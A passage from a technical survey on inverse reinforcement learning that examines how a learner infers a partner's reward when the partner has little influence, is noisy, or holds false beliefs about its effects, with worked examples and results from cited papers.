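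With seven states, seven actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and a margin of 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while the 2019 theorem guarantees a 95% success rate only after more than a billion. All five methods that Komanduru and Honorio tested in this setting failed more than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) also reports experiments in which the margin strongly affected how many samples the learner needed.

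Each sample is an observed transition. The learner in both papers already knows the optimal policy but has to estimate what each action does, so the number of samples grows as 1/m² even though the partner never errs. When an optimal partner chooses +1, the learner can infer the partner's goal only if it knows which state +1 makes more likely. If the learner doesn't know this and ε is 0.05, it needs to see the results of about 1,080 trials of each action to be right 99% of the time.

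Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a tiny error in the transition probabilities can reverse the inferred reward. In their example, the expert's action leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability slightly above one half, and otherwise to a bad state, worth −1. If the learner's estimate is slightly below one half, only rewards that make the bad state at least as good as the other one explain the action. Every such reward is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two states, however small the error in the probability. (The paper prints the inequality between the two states the other way round, but that would not give the distance it states.)

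This sudden reversal occurs only with restricted classes of rewards, such as state-only ones. If the reward may also depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action can make up for a small error in the probabilities, so the set of feasible rewards changes gradually. For this wider class, Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the whole feasible set grows as the inverse square of the permitted error. Their bound is for the hardest problems of a given size, and they leave open which property of an individual problem should replace the margin.

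### Powerless, careless or nearly indifferent

A learner that sees a partner choose almost at random may conclude that the partner doesn't care what happens. But the log-odds in the two-state example are β × γ × ε × v, and the partner's choices reveal only this product. Three very different partners can therefore behave identically:

| Partner | ε | β | Extra reward in the good state | Log-odds | Loss if the learner pursues the wrong state (λ = 0.5) |
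|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly powerless | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Nearly indifferent | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three partners choose the better action 61% of the time. More observations let the learner estimate this percentage more precisely, but it still can't tell which partner it has.

A learner that knows the transition probabilities knows ε, so it can tell when the partner has little influence. This matters most when the partner has more influence over some things than others. Suppose the partner also gets a reward of 0.1 when a lamp is on, and its action shifts the probability of that by 0.5. The log-odds of it choosing to switch on the lamp are 0.45, the same as for its choice between L and R when ε is 0.05. A learner that ignored influence would conclude that the partner cares equally about the lamp and about L versus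 R, when it cares ten times as much about L versus R.

Knowing the transitions doesn't let an observer tell carelessness from weak preference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a theorem on how far a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward, but the theorem takes β as given, as does the version by Skalse and Abate. In their simulations, Kleine Büning and colleagues estimate β together with the reward, fixing the scale by considering only non-negative rewards that sum to 1. Even then, in the two-state example, rewards of 1 and 0 with β at 10 imply the same choices as rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 with β at 100, so which of the two the learner favors depends on its prior.

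This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to choose between L and R, but it matters if the learner must weigh the partner's goal against something of known value, such as the electricity used to pursue that goal.

One remedy is to watch the partner in a task where the learner already knows the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without such a calibration reward. In the two-state example, suppose both agents know that L is worth 1 and R is worth 0, and the learner must decide whether the partner is careful (β = 10) or careless (β = 1). With ε at 0.5, reaching an expected 99-to-1 ratio takes about 10 actions if the partner is careful and 4 if it is careless. With ε at 0.05, it takes about 230 if the partner is careful, so calibration works much better in a task where the partner has more influence.

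*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested whether estimating β helps, using both simulations and human participants. Fitting β to each kind of feedback improved the inferred rewards, even when people's errors were systematic rather than random. Overestimating β could seriously harm reward learning. In the two-state example, if ε is 0.5 and the learner assumes that β is 10 when it is really 1, a single action makes the learner 98.9% confident in a conclusion that is right only 61% of the time. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes the calibration method and reports that the method's inventors warn of possible limitations. One risk is that people may be more careful in the calibration task than in the real one.

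Response times are another source of information. Noisy choices alone reveal preferences only under assumptions about the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that choices can reveal preferences without those assumptions if the response times meet a certain condition, which standard models of decision-making satisfy. Response times could therefore help distinguish a careless partner from one with weak preferences. But if they depend only on how much the partner's actions differ in value, they would not distinguish weak preferences from low influence, because both make that difference smaller.

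All of these inferences also assume that the reward depends only on the state. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and choose among the compatible rewards by a least-squares rule, which in effect favours the smallest. They present the rule as a way to pick one representative, not to find the true reward. For the nearly powerless partner in the table, the rule would pick a reward in which playing +1 is itself worth 0.045 more than playing −1, while L is worth only about 0.002 more than R, compared with a true difference of 1.

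## What an observer can learn by changing the partner's surroundings

Each time a learner with some influence commits, it chooses which problem the partner has to solve. In the corridor, a learner that always unlocks the right-hand door never finds out what the left-hand cell is worth. If it instead chooses the door by coin toss, an optimal partner pushes towards the more valuable end, so the learner can tell from one reply which end that is.

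If the learner has no influence, P(s′ | s, a, b) is the same for every learner action a, so every commitment induces the same environment. Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that the problem is then ordinary IRL, in which the learner watches one agent in one fixed environment. The learner can't make the partner's behaviour more informative, but it loses nothing in this environment by not knowing the reward, since its actions make no difference.

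### An environment that leaves one explanation

Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the partner replies optimally and that the learner can induce any transition probabilities. They prove that a single commitment can then have an optimal reply that is consistent only with positive affine transformations of the true reward and with constant rewards, which are consistent with any reply.

The proof treats a reward as a point in a space with N dimensions, one for each state. It needs only two partner actions, so the partner's choice in each state gives one linear inequality. This inequality limits the possible rewards to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The proof constructs the N half-spaces so that they overlap only in the intended rewards.

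1. The true reward and the constant reward span a plane. Take N − 2 directions at right angles to this plane and to each other, and add one more direction, equal to minus their sum. If a reward has a non-negative product with all N − 1 directions, every product must be zero, because the directions add up to zero. The reward therefore lies in the plane.
2. The last direction is the true reward minus its average. It cuts the plane in half and keeps the half in which the true reward has a non-negative weight.
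3. One partner action, the "even" one, leads to every state with probability 1/N. The other, the "tilted" one, is a perturbed copy: its probabilities in state s are 1/N minus the entries of the direction assigned to s. These entries sum to zero, so the probabilities still sum to 1, and making the entries small enough keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.

If a partner always plays the even action, its expected reward from the next step on does not depend on its current state. The value of a state is therefore its reward plus a constant, and the test for a feasible reward reduces to the N inequalities.

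Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The construction then gives the following environment.

| Present state | Even action: chances of A, B, C | Tilted action: chances of A, B, C | What choosing the even action implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | B is worth at least the average of A and C |
| B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | B is worth at most the average of A and C |
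| C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | C is worth at least as much as A |

If the partner plays the even action everywhere, B must be worth the average of A and C, and C must be worth at least as much as A. Only the true reward and the constant reward satisfy both conditions, up to scale and an added constant.

The partner needs very little influence in this environment. Its influence in the table is 2/3 in every state, but we could divide every perturbation by a thousand and the inequalities would be the same. A flawless partner would reply in the same way with an influence of 0.00067. (A noisy partner would need vastly more observations, for the reasons given in the previous section.)

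If the partner has no influence, the perturbations vanish and so do the inequalities. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that the learner can induce any transitions, which rules out a powerless partner. Such a learner can make the partner's two actions lead to different states with certainty. Commitment can't raise the partner's influence above its worst-case value, so that value must already be 2 in every state.

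The assumption also requires the learner to have a separate action for every way of assigning next states to the partner's actions. In a maze with 49 cells and four directions, that is 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, learner actions in every cell. Kleine Büning and colleagues themselves call the assumption very strong.

### A test of a guess

A more basic obstacle to using the theorem is that the learner must already know the reward to build the ideal environment that the theorem proves exists. To build the one in the table, for example, the learner has to know that B's value is exactly halfway between A's and C's.

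Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore draw a more modest corollary, that the learner can check any guess at the reward in a single episode. It builds the environment that would be ideal if the guess were correct, observes the partner's response, and uses linear programming to check whether the feasible rewards are exactly the affine transformations of the guess. This procedure tests a guess but doesn't help the learner find one, and because there are infinitely many possible rewards, a learner that guessed at random would almost certainly never find the right one.

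The test also depends on how the partner breaks ties. In states A and B of the example, both actions lead to next states worth 0.5 on average, so the partner has no reason to prefer either. The theorem guarantees only that *some* optimal reply identifies the reward. Suppose the partner plays the tilted action in A and the even action in B and C. This reply is optimal, but it implies only that B is worth at most the average of A and C. With γ = 0.9, if A is worth 0 and C is worth 1, B could be worth anything from −2.33 to 0.5.

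In general, the partner is indifferent in N − 1 of the N states. The inequalities from these states determine the reward only if the partner breaks every tie the same way, always choosing the even action or always the tilted one. With ten states, only 2 of the 512 possible tie-breaking patterns meet this condition. With any other pattern, the test fails even though the guess was right.

With at least three states, identifying the partner's reward up to an affine transformation requires ties between its optimal actions. If the partner strictly prefers its chosen action in every state, a small enough change to any state's reward leaves its policy optimal, so the feasible rewards include many that are not affine transformations of the true one.

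The learner can get around the problem by repeating the commitment. An optimal partner that replies differently to the same commitment must be indifferent between the replies. If it breaks each tie by tossing a fair coin, ten repetitions reveal all nine ties in the ten-state case with probability about 98%. Repetition never reveals the ties if the partner always breaks them the same way. A Boltzmann-rational partner eventually reveals them, because it chooses equally good actions equally often.

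A passed test can also mislead in one case. A partner that cares about nothing might happen to play the even action everywhere, which would confirm any guess. The corollary overlooks this case, but the mistake would be harmless because every policy is then equally good.

### Searching for the reward

A failed test still helps the learner narrow down B's value. Suppose the true value is 0.6. The partner then strictly prefers the even action in A and the tilted action in B, which shows that B is worth at least 0.5. The learner can next build the environment for a guess of 0.75, then one for 0.625, and so on, halving the range of possible values with each reply.

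*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had already turned this idea into a complete algorithm. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer tried too few environments. Their observer can choose any transitions and sees an optimal agent's whole policy in each environment.

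The algorithm first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or swap to the other state in the pair. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. For each of the other states, the algorithm then lets the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that ends in either the best state or the worst. It adjusts the probability of the best state by bisection until the agent is nearly indifferent, and that probability gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

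Because the algorithm bisects all states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For a maze with 49 cells and an error of at most 0.01, it needs at most 19 environments: six for the best cell, six for the worst and seven for the gambles. The algorithm also handles ties, because when the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble, the state's value is on the boundary shared by both halves, so either choice is truthful.

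Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an observer could choose any transitions, so they also study an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. A greedy rule picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of rewards even if the partner gave its least informative reply. If the best possible strategy can guarantee to rule out a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within e of that volume in at most n × ln(V/e) experiments, where V is an upper limit on the whole volume. But this guarantee is only relative to the best strategy for that list. If the partner is powerless in every environment on the list, even the best strategy rules out nothing.

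### Learning while cooperating

The observer in these experiments chooses environments without regard to how much reward the agent collects along the way. But when a learner shares its partner's reward, both get less of it if the learner spends an episode on an informative but unhelpful environment.

By contrast, the algorithm that Kleine Büning and colleagues propose for optimal partners never chooses a commitment to gain information. It uses random weights to pick one of the feasible rewards and commits to the best policy for it. Each of the partner's replies adds inequalities to those from earlier episodes. These are linear in the reward, so linear programming finds the next candidate quickly. If that candidate is the constant reward, the learner draws new weights.

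Finding a good commitment depends on the earlier assumption that if a candidate reward leads the learner to a bad commitment, some optimal reply rules that candidate out. The partner must also break ties among optimal replies at random, so that it sometimes gives this one.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret then converges to zero by grouping rewards that make the same set of replies optimal for a given commitment. A reply that rules out the candidate also rules out its whole group. There are finitely many groups because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and each bad commitment has at least some fixed chance of eliminating a group.

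This argument also proves the stronger result that the learner's *total* regret stays finite, because the learner can make only finitely many bad commitments. However, the number of groups grows with the number of policies and can be enormous. A learner with six actions in each of 49 cells has about 10³⁸ deterministic policies, so the proof gives no useful information about how long learning takes.

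The assumption fails even in the corridor. Suppose that the left-hand cell is worth 100 and the right-hand cell 1, and that the learner starts by unlocking the right-hand door. The partner pushes right, which doesn't rule out a candidate reward that values only the right-hand cell. In a later episode, the random weights favour the left-hand cell, so the learner unlocks the left-hand door, and the partner pushes left. That doesn't rule out the candidate either, because a partner that valued only the right-hand cell would gain nothing from any action when only the left-hand door opens.

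From then on, the learner unlocks the wrong door in about half of all episodes and loses about 87 in reward each time. Choosing the door by coin toss in a single episode would identify the correct candidate, but the algorithm never tries this because a coin toss is not the best commitment for any candidate it considers.

In the two-state example, by contrast, the assumption holds for any ε above 0. If the learner wrongly pursues R, the partner still pushes towards L, and this rules out the candidate at once.

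If the partner has no influence, no reply can rule out a candidate, so the assumption can hold only if no candidate ever leads to a bad commitment. One candidate is the true reward with its sign flipped, and the best policy for this candidate is the worst policy for the true reward. The assumption requires even this policy to be good, so the best and worst policies must earn the same. The guarantee therefore covers a partner without influence only in environments where the learner's actions don't affect the reward it earns.

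### Two environments and a rank condition

Observing a noisy partner in one environment is never enough to determine its reward if that reward may also depend on the partner's own actions, because the function v in the earlier formula is still unknown. Changing the reward by changing v is called *potential shaping*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the transitions are fixed, this is essentially the only ambiguity left, even with infinitely many states and actions.

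A second environment can remove the ambiguity, because the same reward has to explain both policies. Let M₁ᵦ and M₂ᵦ be the matrices of next-state probabilities for partner action b in the two environments. Let p₁ and p₂ be the partner's policies there, and v₁ and v₂ the unknown values. Applying the earlier formula to both environments and equating the results gives, for every action b,

(I − γ₁M₁ᵦ) v₁ − (I − γ₂M₂ᵦ) v₂ = (1/β) [log p₂(b) − log p₁(b)].

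With N states there are 2N unknowns. One combination always stays undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward does not change any choices. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to this constant if the left-hand side is zero only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a necessary and sufficient condition that is easy to check. The matrix formed by stacking the equations for all actions must have rank 2N − 1. With three environments, the larger matrix must have rank 3N − 1.

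The staircase light makes a small example. The light is on when the two switches match, and having it on is worth 1. Suppose that putting its switch up also costs the partner 0.3 in effort, that β is 10 and that γ is 0.9. If the learner puts its own switch up with probability p, the partner's log-odds of "up" over "down" are

10 × [0.9 × (2p − 1) − 0.3].

| How often the learner puts its switch up | Partner's influence in the induced environment | Log-odds of "up" | Angle to the first commitment |
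|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 6 | 0° |
| Three times in four | 1 | 1.5 | 18° |
| Half the time | 0 | −3 | 42° |
| Never | 2 | −12 | 84° |

Log-odds of 6 fit a light worth 1 with an effort cost of 0.3 and a light worth 0.67 with no effort cost equally well. Any other row of the table distinguishes the two. For example, if the learner puts its switch up half the time, the partner can't affect the light, so log-odds of −3 must be due to effort alone. The learner can therefore learn from an environment where the partner has no influence by comparing it with one where the partner has some.

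The last column shows how well each commitment complements "always". *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. For each environment, the reward changes that the learner can't detect form a space. The smallest angle between two such spaces is always zero, because both contain the changes that add the same amount to every reward. The paper proves that the larger the next angle is, the better the inferred reward carries over to a new environment. In the staircase example, the learner therefore does best to watch the partner once with its own switch always up and once with it always down.

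Even when the rank condition holds, the equations are hard to use if the partner has little influence. With no influence, the equations are the same for every action, and the rank is N instead of 2N − 1. With a little influence, the rank can reach 2N − 1, but N − 1 of the matrix's singular values (which indicate how strongly the equations respond to each combination of unknowns) are at most proportional to that influence. Small singular values amplify the effect of errors in the partner's estimated policy, which is why Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned. If the switches control the light only one time in a hundred, and it comes on at random otherwise, the largest angle the learner can create is about 1°.

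If the environments differ only in the discount factor, the condition is that the differences between the partner's actions, M₁ᵦ − M₁ᵦ′ for all pairs of actions, have a combined rank of N − 1. The same condition makes a state-only reward identifiable from one environment. In the two-state example, it holds whenever ε is above 0. A patient partner gives more weight to the next state relative to the effort of its present action, so comparing it with an impatient partner separates the two motives.

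### Influence that reveals nothing, and how to use it

A learner with a lot of influence can still create uninformative environments. In the two-state example, suppose the learner always plays +1 in one episode and always plays −1 in the next. The two environments differ greatly, but in both, the partner's action shifts the probability of L by ε and the good state is worth 1 more than the bad one. The rank is therefore 2 rather than the required 3, so an observer still couldn't separate a penalty for effort from the value of L.

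The learner does better if its action depends on the present state. Suppose it plays +1 in L and −1 in R, which tends to keep the pair in its current state. With λ = 0.6, reaching the good state is then worth 2.17 more than reaching the bad one, because the advantage tends to last. If ε > 0, comparing this commitment with one that ignores the state gives a rank of 3.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment, because adding a constant to the reward for each value of the variable never changes anyone's choices.

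Anything the learner alone controls can also be exogenous to the partner. Suppose the learner sets the heating on a fixed timetable in the office with the disconnected thermostat, so the worker can't affect the room temperature. Unless something else links the worker's actions to temperature, as the jumper did, the learner can try every timetable without finding out which temperature the worker prefers.

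The learner can solve this problem by tying the heating to something the worker does control. If the learner heats the room to 22 degrees when a desk lamp is on and to 18 when it is off, and says so in advance, the worker's use of the lamp shows which temperature is better. The same method works in the two-state example with ε = 0 if the partner can switch a lamp freely and the learner commits to playing +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off. Switching the lamp on now makes L more likely two steps later, and the difference in value is γ²λ, as it was for the learner that copied its partner's last action.

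A partner that controls anything the learner can see can use it to reveal its reward, provided that the learner can respond and the partner knows how the learner will respond. This may justify the lamp raising the partner's measured influence to 2, which looked like a defect of the measure because nobody cared about the lamp.

### Predicting the partner and choosing a commitment

An observer often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also gives an exact condition for a reward inferred in two environments to produce the right behaviour in a third. The condition holds when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow the reward down any further. For example, wind that blows at random across a grid is exogenous, so an observer can never fully identify the reward. But after watching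 experts under enough different wind patterns, the observer can work out the best policy for any other pattern.

One environment can also be strictly more useful than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a reward learned in one environment also works in a second, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

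A learner that acts alongside its partner, however, needs more than this kind of transfer. Transfer lets it predict how the partner will respond to a new commitment, but it also has to know which commitment is best. With a fixed heating timetable, for example, the learner can predict what the worker will do at every temperature and still not know which temperature to choose.

The same distinction limits the most recent guarantees. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments and sees a few noisy demonstrations in each. The learner knows how noisy the expert is and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first goes through the whole list, then always picks the environment that can reveal the most about aspects of the reward that affect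 behaviour and are still uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in the worst environment on the list then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. This matters when each environment is a commitment, since there may be 10³⁸ of them. But the warm-up gets longer as the list grows, so the learner would have to start from a shortlist.

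In an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term. This term covers aspects of the reward that affect behaviour there but that no environment on the list reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

The loss in these theorems is the loss of an agent that takes over the expert's role. If the partner has no influence and the reward depends only on the state, this loss is zero for every candidate reward, as with imitation, so the guarantee holds trivially.

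Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which the current estimate is likely to perform worst. This criterion tends to avoid mazes that nobody can solve, but the rule of Villin and colleagues often picks them. When walls block every goal but leave the other cells open, a noisy expert wanders at random, which shows that the cells it can reach are all worth the same.

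## Reward inference when beliefs about influence are wrong

The results on reward inference so far assume that the learner knows how its partner thinks the environment works. But people often overestimate or underestimate the effects of their actions. A partner chooses whatever looks best according to its own model, so what its choices reveal about its reward depends on how much influence it thinks it has, not how much it actually has.

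### Choices follow believed influence

In the two-state example, let ε̂ be the value of ε that the partner believes in. A Boltzmann-rational partner's log-odds of +1 over −1 are then

βγε̂ × (r(L) − r(R)).

The true ε does not appear. The table takes β as 10, γ as 0.9 and L as the good state.

| True ε | Believed ε̂ | How often the partner plays +1 | A learner that knows ε̂ infers | A learner that assumes ε̂ = ε infers |
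|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 98.9% | L is better | nothing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | nothing | L or R, at random |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 29% | L is better | R is better |

The partner in the first row, like the office worker with the disconnected thermostat, achieves nothing by acting, but three of its actions are enough to identify its goal with a 1% error rate. The proof that a powerless partner reveals nothing therefore applies only when the partner knows it is powerless. A learner that wrongly assumes the partner knows this will ignore useful evidence from its actions.

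In the second row, a capable partner thinks it is powerless and acts at random. The pair gets 2.25 less total reward than it would with a partner that always chooses correctly. The random actions can also badly mislead a learner that thinks the partner knows its own strength. Each action then shifts the learner's log-likelihood ratio between "L is good" and "R is good" by 4.5 either way. After 100 random actions, the counts of +1 and −1 differ by about 8 on average, so the log ratio is around 36 in magnitude. The learner is then practically certain of the goal, but it is wrong half the time because the actions were random.

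The partner in the third row is wrong about the direction of its effect. It wants L, so it usually plays −1, and the learner concludes that it wants R. With λ at 0.6, pursuing R hurts the pair far more than the partner's own wrong actions do. More observations make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

A partner's illusion of control helps a learner that knows what the partner believes, because the partner's actions reveal its goal and its mistakes do no damage.

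Reward inference depends on the model the partner plans with, which may be simpler than what the partner knows. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) considers people who plan with a simplified version of a task because the full version is too hard to think through. A partner that simplified by ignoring small effects might treat an ε of 0.05 as zero, and its actions would then reveal nothing about its reward.

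### When the learner gets the size of the belief wrong

Suppose the partner correctly believes that ε is 0.5, but the learner thinks the partner believes it is 0.05. The partner's log-odds are 4.5. A partner that believed ε was 0.05 would have these log-odds only if β times the reward difference were 100, so the learner infers 100 when the true value is 10. It therefore overestimates the strength of the preference tenfold if it knows β, or the partner's reliability tenfold if it knows the reward difference.

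The learner still pursues the right state, but it overestimates how much that state is worth. With λ at 0.5, choosing the right action instead of the wrong one is worth 0.45 per step. A learner that overestimates the preference tenfold would spend up to 4.5 on electricity to choose the right action.

Mistaking the direction of the effect is much worse than mistaking its size, and when the partner has little influence, a small error in the estimate can get the direction wrong. If ε̂ is 0.5, it can be off by 0.4 and the learner can still infer the right goal, but if ε̂ is 0.005, an error of 0.006 can reverse the inference.

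### Proved limits under mismatched transitions

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about an agent an IRL method can tolerate. A wrong β is harmless by their standard, since the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. But under any of the usual models of behaviour, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to give even the right optimal policies unless the learner has the transition probabilities exactly right. They presumed that a nearly correct transition model would still lead to nearly correct policies, but left this question to later work.

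In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The distance between the two can be 0.5 on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1.

This is because their rewards may depend on the action and the next state together. Suppose the learner thinks that +1 leads to L with probability 0.5, but the true probability, which the partner knows, is 0.501. Suppose the rewards also include a bonus of 500 whenever +1 leads to L and a penalty of 500 whenever it leads to R. In the learner's model these cancel out on average, so the learner can't rule them out from the partner's behaviour. In the real environment they make +1 worth 1 more, which is as much as the difference between L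 and R. If the error were ten times smaller, a bonus and penalty ten times larger would have the same effect.

A state-only reward can't include terms like these. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. Restricting them to state-only rewards helps in the two-state example, because an error then changes the inferred goal only if it reverses the sign of ε̂.

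Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, obtained a more reassuring result for a different problem. Their expert understands its own environment, but the learner has to act in another one. The learner sees how often the expert visited each state and looks for a policy that visits the states equally often. If d is the largest L1 distance between the two environments' transition probabilities, the mismatch costs the learner at most

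γ × R × d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward. Centring rewards of 0 and 1 on zero makes R one half, and the limit becomes the simulation lemma's.

The example has a start state, a good end state worth 1 per step and a bad end state worth −1 per step. One action leads to the good state and the other to the bad state. In the expert's environment, though, the first action fails with probability e and leads to the bad state, so the expert sometimes ends up there even though it always takes the first action. The learner's environment has no such failures, so to match how often the expert visits each state, the learner has to choose the bad state deliberately with probability e. With e at 0.1 and the discount factor γ at 0.9, it loses 1.8 of a possible 9 in expected return.

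Viano and colleagues call their limit tight because of this example. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but it doesn't show that the loss can reach the limit, which is 18 here.

One remedy is to have the learner plan as if an opponent sometimes took over and made the worst possible move. If the opponent takes over with probability e, the learner attributes the expert's bad outcomes to the opponent and loses nothing. In simulated grids, this method's performance fell much less than the standard method's as the mismatch grew, but it did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. It also requires a rough estimate of the size of the mismatch.

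This theorem doesn't cover a partner with false beliefs. Such a partner acts in the real environment, so the states it visits reflect its mistakes as well as its goal, and matching those states reproduces the mistakes.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from rewards

The learner cannot fully infer both the partner's reward and its beliefs from the same behaviour. A partner that wants L and thinks +1 leads to L acts exactly like one that wants R and thinks +1 leads to R. Reversing both the reward and the belief leaves the log-odds unchanged, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish the two partners.

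Rawat and Rust (2026) make the general point in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting unknowns. With two states and two actions, a policy consists of two numbers, one probability per state. The policy depends on a discount factor, four free transition probabilities and at least two rewards, even if we fix the reward of one action in each state.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that such a preference is not enough to learn both a reward and a model of behaviour from a single dataset. In the two-state example, the right explanation and its mirror image are equally simple.

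Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists can estimate from data. This assumption doesn't help with a partner whose beliefs are wrong. Another option is to find a situation where the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so their choices of where to serve reveal how they think each direction affects their chances.

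### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into a general method. The learner first watches a person perform tasks with known goals and infers what the person thinks each action does. It then uses these inferred beliefs to work out the person's goals in new tasks, assuming the beliefs stay the same.

One known task may not be enough to infer the person's beliefs. If the model of those beliefs can take any form, whatever the person does will fit a model in which every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or restrict the model to next states that the person could actually reach.

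In the two-state example, one task with known rewards is enough to infer ε̂, because nothing else is unknown. Suppose both agents know that L is worth 1 and R is worth 0. The log-odds are then 9ε̂, so the learner can infer both the size and the direction of the belief. Reaching an expected likelihood ratio of 99 to 1 between ε̂ = 0.1 and ε̂ = −0.1 takes about 12 actions. If β is also unknown, the learner can still estimate the product βε̂ from this task, which is all it needs to measure the reward difference in the next one. If the product is zero, the learner knows that random choices don't imply indifference.

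In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a user with false beliefs, but it succeeded once Reddy and colleagues supplied the beliefs they had inferred from known tasks. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than guessing but much worse than estimating beliefs first and then rewards.

The method was also tested on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft. The participants played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant used the inferred model of how they thought the game worked to work out where each player was trying to go next, then took the action that would actually move the spacecraft there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point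 scale.

The study can't confirm that the players held these beliefs. A player with slow reactions might understand the game perfectly and still play as if the game were slower. The assistance could work in either case, but an inference about what the player wants in a different kind of task might fail if the player doesn't hold these beliefs.

### Other sources of evidence

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs together without any known tasks. They assume that the expert's model predicts the observed transitions fairly well, and a parameter sets how strong this assumption is. Without some such assumption, they note, one can't distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs.

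The assumption leads to errors when the partner has an illusion of control. If the learner assumes that ε̂ must be close to the true value of 0, say 0.005, it can explain log-odds of 4.5 only by a reward difference of 100. It then infers that the partner cares intensely about the outcome, when the partner is actually overestimating its own influence. Wei and colleagues' method outperformed the methods it was compared with in simulated robot control, but those experiments tested the resulting policy, not the inferred beliefs.

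Listing the possible beliefs in advance also makes joint inference feasible. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) does this for beliefs about the present state, such as which box holds a key, and calculates the probability of every combination of goal, belief and state. The list grows quickly, since dividing ten equal units of belief among ten possible states already gives 92,378 possible beliefs.

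In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict people's rewards from their behaviour, without modelling their beliefs. The training data come from people whose rewards are known, so the method works only if new partners resemble them. Suppose 90% of optimal partners understand the direction of their effect and 10% have it backwards. One action then identifies the goal with 90% confidence, and further actions from the same partner do not raise that confidence.

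Asking the partner to compare outcomes avoids the problem of influence. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who share a goal but disagree about whether a robot can pass through a wall and emerge on the other side of a grid. They choose differently between short stretches of robot behaviour. The method recovers the same reward from both by estimating separately how good each person thinks the final position is. In the two-state example, even a partner that thinks it is powerless could say whether it prefers the pair to be in L or R.

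A learner that can't ask may be able to use its own influence. Suppose the partner has its own effect backwards, with ε̂ at −0.1, but understands the learner's effect, with λ at 0.6. If the learner announces that it will copy the partner's last action, the partner's log-odds of +1 become

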